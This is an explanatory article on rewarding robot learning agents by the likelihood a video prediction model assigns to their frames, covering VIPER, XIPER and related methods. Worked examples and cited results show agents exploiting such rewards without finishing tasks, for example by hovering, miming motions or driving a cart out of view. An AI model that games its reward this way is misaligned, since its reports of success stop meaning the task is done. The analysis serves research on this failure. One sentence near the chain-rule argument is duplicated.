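# Looking like the expert versus finishing the task: rewards based on the likelihood of video

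## What is a likelihood reward, and how does it differ from rewarding the goal?

A likelihood reward is a training signal, derived from recordings of a task done well, for robots and other agents that learn by trial and error. Engineers first train a video model on the recordings to assign a probability to the next frame, given the frames before it. Then they record the agent on video as it practises (in a simulator, they use the rendered images) and reward it at every step according to the probability the model assigns to its newest frame. The more the agent's video resembles the recordings, the more reward it collects. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form of the method, called VIPER. Researchers in 2026 still build on VIPER and test their own methods against it.

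A likelihood reward doesn't measure whether the agent has finished the task. The agent often finishes anyway, because the experts in the recordings do, but sometimes it gets stuck partway while its behaviour still looks just like an expert's.

### Policy, reward, return

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. At each time step the agent receives an observation (here, a camera picture), chooses an action such as a small movement of a robot arm, and gets back a number, the reward, together with the next observation. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, write it as π(a | o): a probability for each action a, given the observation o. Training changes the policy so that the expected return goes up. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, meaning one attempt at the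 task, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps adds about 0.37 to the return, so an agent gets a higher return by earning it sooner.

The designer uses the reward to specify what the algorithm should learn. If only the reward changes, the same algorithm will learn a different behaviour.

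### Why take the reward from video?

Writing a good reward by hand is harder than it sounds. For a robot arm that should pick up a bowl, the obvious choice is a reward of 1 when the bowl is in the air and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse task reward, which *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes as a 0/1 indicator of success. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general version, a reward that equals 1 if and only if the agent reaches the goal state.

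Such a reward is easy to define but can be hard to learn from. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and almost never lifts a bowl, so it receives a long string of zeros that don't show which of its movements came closer. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give the example of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. They report that learning algorithms often fail to find a single positive reward in games of this type.

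The traditional remedy is a dense reward, which gives some credit at every step: a little for moving the gripper nearer to the bowl, a little more for closing the fingers on the rim, and so on up to the lift. Someone has to write a new formula for each task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* that these formulas typically use a simulator's internal state, such as the exact position of every object. A real robot with a camera doesn't have access to that information. In their survey of video models in robotics, *Robotic Video World Models*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) cite the difficulty of building reward functions by hand as one reason researchers have turned to video for them.

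Expert video is a recording of a task done well, with no reward labels and no record of the actions, meaning the motor commands that produced the motion. In a video of someone lifting a bowl, each frame shows what a good attempt looks like at that moment. The frames provide a comparison for the agent at every step, without anyone having to write a reward formula.

The missing actions rule out the simplest kind of imitation. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to output the expert's action for each observation, and without a list of the expert's actions it cannot begin. Ordinary footage doesn't come with such a list. (The "expert" need not be a person, by the way. Yang and colleagues recorded theirs, 50 episodes for each task, from reinforcement-learning agents that they had trained beforehand.)

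Before VIPER, most methods for learning rewards from action-free demonstrations were adversarial. A classifier learns to tell the agent's observations from the expert's, and the agent earns reward when the classifier gets it wrong. Since the two train against each other, the process is touchy. Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, argue that a classifier is also prone to pick up on irrelevant differences between expert and imitator. Their own method, FORM, dropped the classifier and fitted two predictive models, one to the expert's observations and one to the agent's. The agent's reward was the difference

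rₜ = ln p_expert(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) − ln p_agent(xₜ | xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the observation at time t. Jaegle and colleagues derived this from the aim of making the agent's sequences of observations follow the same probability distribution as the expert's. They worked with low-dimensional measurements of the body's state, not with images. VIPER moved the idea to video and kept only the first term.

### How VIPER turns a frame into a number

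VIPER's video prediction model has two parts, which Escontrela and colleagues train one after the other.

The first is a VQ-GAN, a neural network that compresses each video frame. It maps the frame to a small grid of vectors, then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The frame is then a short list of whole numbers that identify those entries, and a decoder can redraw it from the list with little loss.

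The second part, VideoGPT, is an autoregressive transformer, the architecture that underlies language models. It gives a probability to the next code based on the codes so far, as a language model does with words. Training adjusts its parameters to give as much probability as possible to the codes that actually come next in the expert video.

A basic rule of probability then does most of the work. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole video x₁, …, x_T is the probability of the first frame, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

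ln p(x₁, …, x_T) = ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

So the log-probability of a video splits into one number per frame, which is the per-step format that reinforcement learning requires. In the same way, the log-probability of a frame is the sum of the log-probabilities of its codes.

Computing each term from the full history would be expensive for a long video, so in practice the model gets a sliding window that holds only the last k frames. Yang and colleagues, whose method XIPER extends VIPER to agents that look different from the expert, use k = 16. The likelihood reward for a step is then

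rₜ = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, xₜ),

or in words, the logarithm of the probability that the video prediction model gives to the agent's next frame, given the agent's last k frames.

Suppose, for illustration, that a frame consists of 64 codes. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each code that occurs, the reward for the frame is 64 × ln 0.9, or about −6.7. If it assigns each a probability of 0.5, the reward is about −44, a penalty more than six times as large. The reward can't exceed 0 because a probability can't exceed 1, so a "high" likelihood reward is a small penalty. When all episodes have the same length, the minus sign doesn't affect how they rank, because adding the same constant to every step's reward would raise every return equally.

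A frame can be improbable because the physical world doesn't behave that way or because the expert wouldn't have acted that way. A model trained on video without actions can't separate these two reasons. Jaegle and colleagues call it an effect model, since it captures the joint effect of the demonstrator's choices and the environment's dynamics. The agent can change its own choices but not the dynamics, and the likelihood reward pushes those choices towards the expert's.

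### One pass of the training loop

The video model is fully trained before the agent starts to learn, and it stays frozen while the agent learns. It is used only for scoring and never outputs an action.

Suppose the agent is at frame 120 of an episode, with its gripper a few centimetres above the bowl. The policy uses this frame to pick an action, perhaps a short movement downwards. The environment carries it out and returns frame 121. The program compresses the new frame into codes, feeds the preceding frames of the window to the video model, and reads off the log-probability of those codes. This is close to the highest the agent could get if the expert videos also show the gripper going down at this point, and much lower if the gripper has jerked sideways. The program stores the old frame, the action, the reward and the new frame in a replay buffer, which the learning algorithm uses to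 improve the policy. The loop then repeats from frame 121. Yang and colleagues ran most of their agents for 10 million environment steps.

Escontrela and colleagues say their method can be used with any learning algorithm. Their released code uses DreamerV3, which builds its own world model, separate from the video prediction model. The world model learns from the agent's experience to predict what will happen if the agent takes a given action, and the policy trains inside it. The video prediction model has learned only from the expert and has no input for actions. It provides the reward, and the agent has to find out by trial and error which motor commands earn it.

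One more term usually goes into the sum. Early in training nothing the agent does looks much like the recordings, so the likelihood reward alone may not lead it anywhere useful. Designers therefore add an exploration bonus, an extra payment for reaching situations that are unfamiliar to the agent or that its models predict poorly:

total reward = likelihood reward + β × exploration bonus

The weight β sets how much the bonus counts, and Yang and colleagues keep it at 1 in their main experiments. Two kinds of bonus recur in this literature. Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation (RND), in which the bonus is the error one neural network makes in reproducing the output of a second network with fixed random weights. This error shrinks for pictures similar to those the agent has already seen. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues,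 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, which rewards disagreement among several small networks that all predict the next image's features. The agent plans towards places where that disagreement should be large. Yang and colleagues use Plan2Explore, which fits naturally with DreamerV3's world model, while Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues use RND.

### The bowl again

For the bowl, the goal reward is 1 if the bowl is up and 0 if it isn't, regardless of how the arm got there. Something must establish whether the bowl is up, whether that is the simulator's record of its height, a sensor under the table, or a person watching. The likelihood reward needs no such check. It uses a model trained on the expert's recordings to measure how well each frame fits as the next one in an expert's video, given the last few frames.

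Suppose a robot arm makes two attempts to lift a bowl. In the first, it lifts the bowl by hooking the rim with its wrist, which never happens in the recordings. The goal reward is 1, but the likelihood reward is poor for nearly the whole attempt because frame after frame differs from anything in the expert video. In the second, the arm approaches the bowl and opens its gripper over it just as the expert does, then runs out of time. The likelihood reward up to that point is about as good as the expert's own, even though the goal reward is 0.

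The formula has no term for completing the task. A frame xₜ₊₁ in which the bowl leaves the table enters the sum in the same way as one in which the arm is still half a metre away, as a log-probability given the recent past. In a 200-step episode, the frame that shows success is one term in 200, and with γ = 0.99, a reward at the end carries about 13% of the weight of one at the start. Anything the agent did more than k frames ago has no direct effect on its current reward.

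A likelihood reward reflects task completion only through the expert recordings. These end with the bowl in the air, so an agent whose video keeps continuing as theirs do should also end with the bowl in the air. I would not dismiss that argument, and the chain rule makes it fairly precise.

That is a respectable argument, and the chain rule makes it fairly precise.

Without discounting, and with an unlimited window, an episode's likelihood rewards add up to the log-probability of the agent's whole video, excluding the first frame, which the agent doesn't control. An agent that maximises its return therefore aims for the most probable video it can produce. Whether that video ends with the bowl in the air depends on the recordings and on how the model has generalised from them.

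According to Li and colleagues, a likelihood reward doesn't show whether an attempt is going better than it was a second ago, because it measures only how well the current observation agrees with the learned distribution. Huang and colleagues' conditional-entropy reward, a related method, has the same limitation. It is higher when the model's predictions of the next frame vary less.

Under a goal reward, a high return and a finished task are the same thing, but under a likelihood reward an agent can achieve one without the other. A rising reward curve is then weak evidence that the agent has learned the task, so researchers have to check completion separately. For tasks with a clear end, they usually measure the success rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent completes the task. Yang and colleagues, whose tasks are mostly about balancing and moving, trained their agents without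 the benchmark's true reward and then used that reward to grade them. Escontrela and colleagues also trained without task rewards, and their agents reached expert-level control on a wide range of simulated tasks and Atari games.

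## When is looking like the expert enough to get the task done?

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER in 2023 on 28 tasks from three collections. Fifteen came from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the agent controls a simulated body, such as a pole on a cart, a cheetah-like runner or a four-legged walker, and has to balance it, swing it up or drive it forward. Seven were Atari games, and the other six came from RLBench, where a simulated robot arm handles objects on a table. The agents trained on VIPER's reward never received a task reward.

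For the control tasks and the Atari games, Escontrela and colleagues first trained ordinary agents on the true reward and kept their best episodes as expert videos. For RLBench, they generated the videos with motion planners, programs that are given the position of everything in the scene and compute a path for the arm. They compared VIPER with adversarial motion priors (AMP), a method of the older, classifier-based type, and with an agent trained on the true reward.

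VIPER did better than AMP overall. On RLBench it even beat the agent trained on the true reward, because that reward is very sparse. An untrained arm gets almost no signal from it, while the likelihood reward varies from step to step, starting in the first episode.

I read that result mainly as evidence of how hard it is to learn from sparse rewards. Still, the arms completed tasks even though they were never rewarded for completing one.

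### When the learner looks different from the expert

In most of these tests, the learner had the same body and colours as the expert. Yang and colleagues made the tests harder with XIPER in June 2026. In their Color Suite of eight tasks, the expert is orange and the learner is grey. In their Body Suite of three tasks, the learner is thicker than the expert, so it both looks and moves differently.

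XIPER puts a translation network T in front of the video prediction model. T redraws each of the learner's frames in the expert's style, and the reward is the log-probability of the redrawn frame:

rₜ = ln p(T(oₜ) | T(oₜ₋ₖ), …, T(oₜ₋₁)),

where oₜ is the learner's frame at time t.

There are no matched pictures of the two bodies in the same pose, so T has to learn from unmatched footage. Yang and colleagues had both bodies move at random and recorded 50 episodes of each for every task. They trained T against a second network, the critic f, on the objective

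min_T max_f E[f(T(o))] − E[f(o′)] + λ E[c(o, T(o))].

Here o is a frame of the learner, o′ is a frame of the expert's body, and E is an average over frames. Training f widens the gap between its scores for translated and genuine frames, while training T narrows it. The cost c penalises T for changing the picture more than necessary, which helps to preserve the pose. The two networks are trained against each other, much as in adversarial imitation, but this training ends before the agent starts to learn. T and the video prediction model then stay frozen.

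T trains only on random movement, but the reward also has to work on skilled movement. To check this, Yang and colleagues translated frames of a grey expert cheetah and compared them with real frames of the orange one. They measured the difference between the two sets of images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which was fairly low.

They then trained agents for 10 million steps without any task reward and averaged three runs per method. XIPER's agents earned higher true returns than all the baselines on most tasks. The paper gives the count as nine of 12 but lists only 11 tasks. The two adversarial baselines did poorly in both suites, even though one of them, XAIL, used XIPER's translation network and all the methods used the same learning algorithm, DreamerV3.

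The third baseline was plain VIPER, with no translation. It did reasonably well in the Color Suite but very badly in the Body Suite. This is probably because the wrong colour lowers the reward by about the same amount in every frame, which leaves the ranking of episodes unchanged. A thicker body probably lowers the reward more in some poses than in others, which distorts the ranking.

### Goals that are ongoing motions

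All of XIPER's tasks and more than half of VIPER's come from the DeepMind Control Suite, which suits likelihood rewards unusually well. An agent that looks like the expert tends to be completing the task when the goal is an ongoing motion, most of each recording shows the successful state, the expert never pauses, and no near miss looks like success. The Control Suite tasks usually meet most of these conditions.

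Episodes in the DeepMind Control Suite run for a fixed time instead of ending when a goal is reached, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. In Cheetah-run, the reward rises with forward speed up to a target. The last 16 frames give a video model enough information to distinguish fast running from slow, because the legs and the floor move visibly from frame to frame. The true return and the likelihood return are both sums over the same steps.

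Partial imitation is useful when the true reward accumulates over the episode, as it does in running. An agent that runs like the expert for 90% of an episode and then falls over still gets about 90% of the expert's true return. But an arm that copies the first 90% of a bowl-lifting video and then stops hasn't lifted the bowl.

Atari games usually fit as well, since a player who keeps playing well keeps scoring, though the points may come in bursts. RLBench tasks don't fit, because they end in a particular arrangement of objects. VIPER succeeded on them anyway, so an ongoing goal can't be a strict requirement.

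### Recordings that mostly show success

In some control tasks, the agent has to complete one stage before it can start the next. In Cartpole-swingup, the pole starts out hanging down, and the agent has to move the cart to swing the pole up before balancing it. In Cup-catch, a ball on a string has to land in the cup and stay there.

Suppose an expert needs 100 frames of a 1,000-frame episode to swing the pole up and balances it for the other 900. Then 90% of the video model's training frames show success, and an agent that settles into the stage the recordings show most often is doing what the designer wants. But if the arm takes 190 frames to reach and grip the bowl, and the recording stops 10 frames after the lift, 95% of the frames show an unfinished task.

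Expert videos that mostly show success don't guarantee that the agent will finish the task, though. *Overcoming Knowledge Barriers* (Zhang, Becker-Ehmck et al., 2024) used VIPER's reward with a different type of video model, as one part of a larger imitation method. On Cartpole-swingup, the agent drove the cart out of the picture. The motionless scene was easier to predict than balancing, so the video model gave it a high likelihood, even though the expert videos for this task consist largely of successful balancing.

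### Experts that never pause

Pauses in the expert recordings are risky because the model learns from them to assign waiting a high likelihood. After a few identical frames, another is easy to predict, so an agent can earn a good reward by waiting too.

Simulated animals run and swim without pausing, so the agent has no pauses to copy. In the balancing tasks, copying stillness is safe because the task is to hold the pole still once it is upright. RLBench is more informative because its goals are end states, and stopping early could badly hurt an agent's performance. Its recordings come from a motion planner that computes a path to the goal and follows it, so they contain little hesitation to copy. This may be a large part of why VIPER worked there. A person steering an arm by remote control often stops to line up a grasp, so I would expect those recordings to be less suitable.

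Even a short pause in the expert videos can matter. The videos that Zhang and colleagues used start with a few frames of the robot lying on the ground after a reset, and their tests of the reward show that these frames were enough to cause trouble.

### Near-misses that look like success

The likelihood depends on how predictable each part of the picture is, with no extra weight for the part that shows whether the task is done. In the earlier illustration, a frame consists of 64 codes, each with a probability of 0.9. Suppose a robot should slide a window open, and two of the codes cover the window. If the arm moves smoothly but the window stays shut, and the probability of each of those two codes falls to 0.1, the reward for the frame drops by 2 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 4.4. If the window opens but the arm moves a bit clumsily, so that 20 codes fall from 0.9 to 0.5, the reward drops by about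 11.8, which leaves the success with a lower reward than the failure.

*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this type. In one failed attempt at a window-opening task, the robot went through the opening motion in mid-air without touching the handle. Two reward models, VIP and Rank2Reward, rated the attempt too highly because it looked like the real motion. Both models learn from expert videos to estimate how far along the task is, so they are not likelihood rewards. But a likelihood reward works from the same sort of pictures and has no obvious protection against the same mistake. In another failed attempt, at a basketball task, the gripper closed on the ball but never lifted it.

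For most control tasks, near-misses do little harm. A cheetah running at half the expert's speed looks different from the expert and earns a good part of the true reward, so resemblance to the expert and true reward still roughly agree. Cartpole-balance leaves less room for error. When Yang and colleagues deliberately used worse translation networks, agents on the more forgiving locomotion tasks coped with a moderate loss of quality, and some did as well as before or better. On Cartpole-balance, performance collapsed completely after even a modest loss. A balanced pole and one about to fall differ by a few degrees, and a slightly inaccurate translation can blur that difference.

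Both of Liu and colleagues' examples come from Meta-World, a benchmark of arm tasks with definite end states. Li and colleagues found that adding VIPER's reward to the environment's own lowered the final success rate there from 56.8% to 39.9%, and on ManiSkill from 74.6% to 40.9%. These results are compatible with VIPER's win on RLBench, where the agent with the true reward struggled to find any reward and almost any guidance could help. Li and colleagues' agents already succeeded more than half the time without a learned reward, so guidance had less room to help and misleading guidance could do more harm.

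### What the usual check can detect

Before training an agent, researchers can check a learned reward by testing whether it scores expert videos higher than videos of random behaviour. Escontrela and colleagues showed that VIPER's reward does. Yang and colleagues ran the same check on XIPER with 100 Cheetah-run episodes from random and expert policies, and found that the learned reward correlated closely with the true reward, both step by step and over whole episodes.

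A reward that failed this test would be useless, so the test is worth running. But a high correlation is easy to get when the data consist of two groups that lie far apart. Suppose half the episodes are random and half are expert, and that on both the learned and the true return the group averages are d standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within a group. Suppose also that within each group the learned return is pure noise, with no relation to the true one. The correlation over all episodes is then

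(d²/4) / (1 + d²/4).

With d = 6, this is 9/10, so a reward that can't rank any two experts, or any two beginners, would still show a correlation of 0.9.

The formula also leaves out episodes between random and expert, because the data has none. An arm that mimes opening a window, for example, could score near the random group or as high as the experts without changing the correlation. Yet a learning agent spends much of its training producing such in-between episodes, and it moves towards whatever behaviour scores well among them.

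Yang and colleagues also tested a reward model on a physical robot arm that has to reach a target, using expert videos only from simulation. On random real-robot episodes, the learned and true rewards followed similar trends, which is evidence that the reward can track differences among unskilled attempts. But they didn't train an agent on this reward, and random episodes probably include few attempts that almost succeed.

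Zhang and colleagues also tested attempts of intermediate quality. They scored expert episodes together with episodes from another agent's replay buffer, which ranged from very bad to good, and repeated this with video models trained for between 100 and 100,000 steps. With up to 1,000 training steps, the likelihood reward followed the true reward well, and the relation was close to a straight line in the middle of the range. Under good conditions, then, likelihood rewards can rank mediocre attempts in addition to separating the best from the worst.

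With longer training, the relation broke down because the model overfitted. It memorised its few expert videos (10 per task in the control suite), including the opening frames of the robot on the ground. Scores rose further for expert episodes, but they also rose for episodes in which the robot struggled on the ground near its starting position. This produced what Zhang and colleagues call a sharp local maximum among the low performers. An agent there would have to accept a lower reward for a while before it could reach a higher one. The experts still scored highest, so the model could easily have passed a test that only compared their scores with those of random behaviour.

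When Zhang and colleagues trained agents on only VIPER's reward and an exploration bonus, without the rest of their imitation method, the agents didn't reliably learn good behaviour. Those runs lasted 1 million steps, a tenth as long as XIPER's, and some might have succeeded with more training. But on three control tasks where their full method had done poorly, including Cheetah-run, replacing VIPER's reward with the true reward was enough for good performance, which suggests that the learned reward was limiting the agents.

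Stopping the video model's training early avoided the worst of the overfitting. Zhang and colleagues chose 500 training steps for the control suite and support that choice with plots of likelihood reward against true reward. An engineer who uses expert video because no true reward is available can't make those plots.

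## Why can the most likely video be one in which the task is never finished?

Even when nearly every recording in a set shows a finished task, the single most probable video under a model of those recordings can show an unfinished one. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. In 1,000 flips, it will almost always give about 600 heads, but the most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads in a row, which will practically never occur.

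The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its flips. For 1,000 heads, that is 0.6¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²²². A particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹², so it is about 10⁷⁰ times less likely. We still see sequences like the second one in practice because there are so many of them, about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ with exactly 600 heads.

The probability of a video is also a product over many steps, and an agent that maximises its likelihood return is looking for the equivalent of 1,000 heads. Escontrela and colleagues give a second example, a model trained on pictures of handwritten digits. The image it rates most likely is often an empty background, though every training picture contains a digit. (Their answer is the exploration bonus, which favours variety in the agent's videos.)

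*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related distinction to select the 114 methods it surveys. The survey includes a video generator or world model only if it has a component that judges whether the task is fulfilled, because predicted observations only describe what is probable or feasible.

### A hand that hovers

Even in a simple example, the most likely video can leave the task unfinished. Suppose the recordings show a hand hovering over an object. At each step, the hand stays where it is with probability 0.9 and grasps the object with probability 0.1, so the expert hovers for ten frames on average. After the grasp, the picture no longer changes.

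If the episode lasts 20 steps, 88% of experts grasp the object before it ends. The other 12% hover the whole time, so their videos are identical. The successful videos differ in when the grasp happens. A grasp at the first step has a probability of 10%, at the second 9%, at the third 8.1%, and so on. No single successful video reaches 12%, so the most likely video is the one without a grasp.

What an agent does with these recordings depends on how many earlier frames the video prediction model takes into account.

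### Scoring single frames

The simplest model ignores earlier frames and scores each frame by how common it is in the recordings. Suppose the recordings stop five frames after the grasp. An average recording then has ten hovering frames and five with the object in the hand. A hovering frame earns ln(10/15) = −0.41, and a frame with the object in the hand earns ln(5/15) = −1.10.

The agent gets more reward at every step by hovering, so it never grasps, regardless of the episode length or discount factor. If the camera had kept running for 40 frames after the grasp, hovering would make up only 20% of the frames and the agent would grasp at once, even though the experts' skill would be the same.

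Escontrela and colleagues expect a model without context to produce stationary behaviour on many tasks, because the agent can stay in the most common frame.

### Scoring transitions

With one earlier frame as context, the model scores the step from one picture to the next. It no longer matters how common a picture is, only how easy it is to predict from the one before. In the hovering example there are three possible rewards:

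- staying above the object: ln 0.9 = −0.105
- grasping: ln 0.1 = −2.303
- each step after the grasp: ln 1 = 0

The finished state is now the most predictable, and the agent loses no reward there. But to reach it, the agent has to make one improbable transition, which reduces its reward as much as about 22 steps of hovering.

Without discounting, hovering for the remaining T steps earns −0.105 × T, and grasping at once earns −2.303. Hovering scores higher with 21 steps or fewer left (−2.21 for 21 steps), and grasping scores higher from 22 steps on. Hovering first and grasping later scores lower than grasping at once, because the penalty for hovering is added to the penalty for grasping. So in a 200-step episode, an agent that needs 180 steps to reach the object has only 20 left and no incentive to pick it up.

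With unlimited time, the discount factor γ decides. Hovering for ever is worth

−0.105 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = −0.105 / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, hovering for ever has a value of −1.05, which is better than the −2.303 for grasping at once, so the agent never grasps. With γ = 0.99, hovering for ever has a value of −10.5, so the agent grasps at once. The two options are equal at a γ of about 0.954. Hovering first and grasping later is again never the best choice, because its value always lies between those of the other two.

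Published experiments use discount factors above this threshold. Li and colleagues use 0.99, and Escontrela and colleagues use 0.99 or 0.995, depending on the learning algorithm. An agent with those settings would grasp the object in this example. But the threshold rises the longer the experts hesitate. If they hover for more than about 30 frames on average (one second at 30 frames a second), hovering forever scores higher than grasping even at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.995, this happens above about 51 frames.

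A higher frame rate spreads the same pause over more frames, so the pause is less likely to end at any one of them. Predicting each frame from one further back has the opposite effect. If the model uses the frame four steps earlier, a hovering hand is still hovering with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and each step of hovering lowers the log-likelihood by 0.42. The grasp lowers it by 1.07 on each of the four steps for which the earlier frame still shows hovering, or 4.27 in total. Hovering to the end is then more likely than grasping only when 10 or fewer steps remain, instead of 21. Escontrela and colleagues used this spacing on RLBench after agents trained at the full frame rate had learned to move very little.

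They warn in their discussion of limitations that if the environment or the demonstrator is unpredictable, an agent may prefer states in which the video model is least uncertain. The hovering expert is unpredictable in this sense because it grasps at a random moment. Li and colleagues found that VIPER's reward for expert videos rose when they duplicated frames, which also suggests that stillness raises the reward.

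The conditional-entropy reward of Huang and colleagues gives a different result here because it depends only on how spread out the predictions are, not on which frame comes next. While the hand hovers, the reward is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, whether the agent then stays or grasps. After the grasp it is 0. Since grasping earns the same reward as staying on that step, the agent grasps at once if it has at least two steps left. However, if the expert's movements after the grasp were harder to predict than the hovering, this reward would also favour hovering.

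### Longer memory

An expert who has hovered for a long time usually moves on, and a model with enough context can learn this. It makes no difference in the example so far, because the expert decides afresh at each step, so the length of the pause doesn't help predict when it will end. It would help if the expert always hovered for exactly ten frames and then grasped.

A model that sees only one frame learns the same probabilities as before, since nine out of ten hovering frames lead to another hovering frame and one leads to a grasp. A model with a longer window can count hovering frames, but only those within the window. The table shows the probabilities it learns for a window containing only hovering frames.

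| Frames in the window | Probability of staying | Reward for staying | Reward for grasping | Hovering wins with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/10 | −0.105 | −2.303 | 21 steps or fewer left |
| 4 | 6/7 | −0.154 | −1.946 | 12 steps or fewer left |
| 8 | 2/3 | −0.405 | −1.099 | 2 steps or fewer left |
| 10 | 0 | extremely low | 0 | never |

Giving the model a longer memory lowers the reward for hovering and reduces the penalty for grasping. With ten frames of context, the model predicts the grasp exactly when the expert makes it, so the agent loses no reward by grasping then too.

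This protection is limited because, once hovering frames fill the window, the model has no record of how long the pause has lasted. With a window of four frames, the model gives the thousandth hovering frame the same likelihood as the fifth. VIPER's window holds 16 frames for the control tasks and Atari games, and four frames, spaced four steps apart, for RLBench. The window offers little protection if the experts often pause for longer than it covers.

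A window longer than any pause in the recordings has a different problem. If no expert ever hovered for more than ten frames, a window with 16 hovering frames never occurred in training, so the model has to extrapolate. It should give another hovering frame a very low probability, but it may instead have learned the simpler rule that a picture that hasn't changed for several frames won't change in the next one. It would then give hovering a high probability again.

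Experiments on context length have produced conflicting results. Escontrela and colleagues found that longer context improved performance on control tasks, with diminishing returns, and they attribute short-sighted behaviour to short context. Huang and colleagues found that one or two frames were enough for their reward and that performance fell slightly with four or eight, possibly because the model overfitted to the expert videos. Their agents also received a sparse task reward, so the incentive to finish didn't have to come from the video model alone, which may be why a short context was enough.

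### Subtracting the average

Log-probabilities vary greatly in size from task to task, which makes them hard to combine with other rewards. Huang and colleagues therefore standardise their reward by subtracting its mean over the expert videos and dividing by its standard deviation. They also tested a standardised version of VIPER, which did better than the original. Li and colleagues normalise all the learned rewards they compare, using a mean and standard deviation that they compute before training and keep fixed.

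In the hovering example, this step can reverse the result. Suppose the recordings stop at the grasp. The expert's mean reward is then

0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) = −0.325.

Subtracting it makes the reward −0.105 + 0.325 = +0.22 for staying and −2.303 + 0.325 = −1.98 for grasping. If a successful grasp ends the episode, hovering now gives a higher return than grasping at every horizon and with every discount factor, because each step of hovering adds to the return, whereas the grasp reduces it and prevents any further reward. With γ = 0.99, hovering for ever gives a return of about +22.

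Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help. The reward for staying becomes +1/3 and the reward for grasping becomes −3, so the signs stay the same. A large enough separate reward for success could outweigh the difference.

If the episode continues after the grasp, however, subtracting the mean does no harm. Each later step earns 0 + 0.325 = +0.325, which is more than the +0.22 for hovering. The gap between the two is 0.105, as before, and hovering still earns a higher total only when 21 or fewer steps are left.

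If the camera keeps running after the grasp, the many easy frames at the end pull the expert's mean towards 0. With more than 20 such frames per recording, the mean is so close to 0 that staying has a negative reward even after the subtraction.

### Reward signs and episode endings

For any reward function, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c × N to the undiscounted return of an episode with N steps. This doesn't change the ranking of episodes if they all have the same length. If the agent can influence the length, a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter episodes.

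*Reward Centering* (2024) gives the example of a grid world where the agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, so the best policy is to get there as quickly as possible. Subtracting the average reward, which is −1, makes every reward 0, so all policies become equally good, including those that never reach the goal.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) worked out the consequences for adversarial imitation, which bases its rewards on a classifier. Let D be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a move is the expert's. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both increase with D, so they rank single moves in the same order, but they can produce opposite behaviour when episodes vary in length.

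Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states for the positive reward. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A detour goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The reward is about 0.3 for the move from 1 to 2, about 0.48 for the final move, and close to 0 for the move back, which the expert never makes. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the detour. The detour's total is higher because the agent collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice and isn't penalized for moving back.

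They also showed how much the reward's sign can affect behavior without any imitation. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward, and the episode ends if it falls. They replaced the trained classifier with one that always output 0.5, which gave the agent the same positive reward at every step. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score with no information about the expert, because staying upright prolonged the episode and so earned more reward.

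The same positive reward hurt learning on two robot-arm tasks, reaching a block as quickly as possible and pushing one block next to another. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour.

VIPER's raw reward is negative, so every extra step lowers the total, and an agent can score higher by ending the episode early, even by failing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias and reports that the reward log D fails to teach the task when an episode can end in several ways.

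The hovering hand can show this bias too. Suppose it can also knock the object off the table, which ends the episode. The model gives that frame a probability of 0.001, so knocking the object off earns −6.9. With γ = 0.99, this is worse than grasping (−2.3) but better than hovering for ever (−10.5), so an agent that hasn't yet learned to grasp does best by knocking the object away. Subtracting a constant to standardise the reward makes the same agent hover instead, so it still doesn't finish the task.

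Most implementations stop counting rewards when an episode ends, which amounts to a reward of 0 for every later step. Kostrikov and colleagues solve the problem by treating the end as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, and learning a reward for it as for any other state. With this change, the agent quickly learned both arm tasks.

In the standardised hovering example, the correction would give the agent +0.325 for every step after the grasp. With γ = 0.99, grasping is then worth about 30 and hovering about 22, so the agent grasps.

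The correction needs information that a video alone doesn't provide. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2020) points out that the program must know the environment's time limit to distinguish a real ending from an episode that ran out of time. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), someone also has to modify the environment to add the extra states.

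It can also fail if good and bad endings lead to the same final state. Knocking the object off the table would then earn the same later rewards as grasping it. In the example, knocking it off would be worth nearly 26, less than grasping it but more than hovering.

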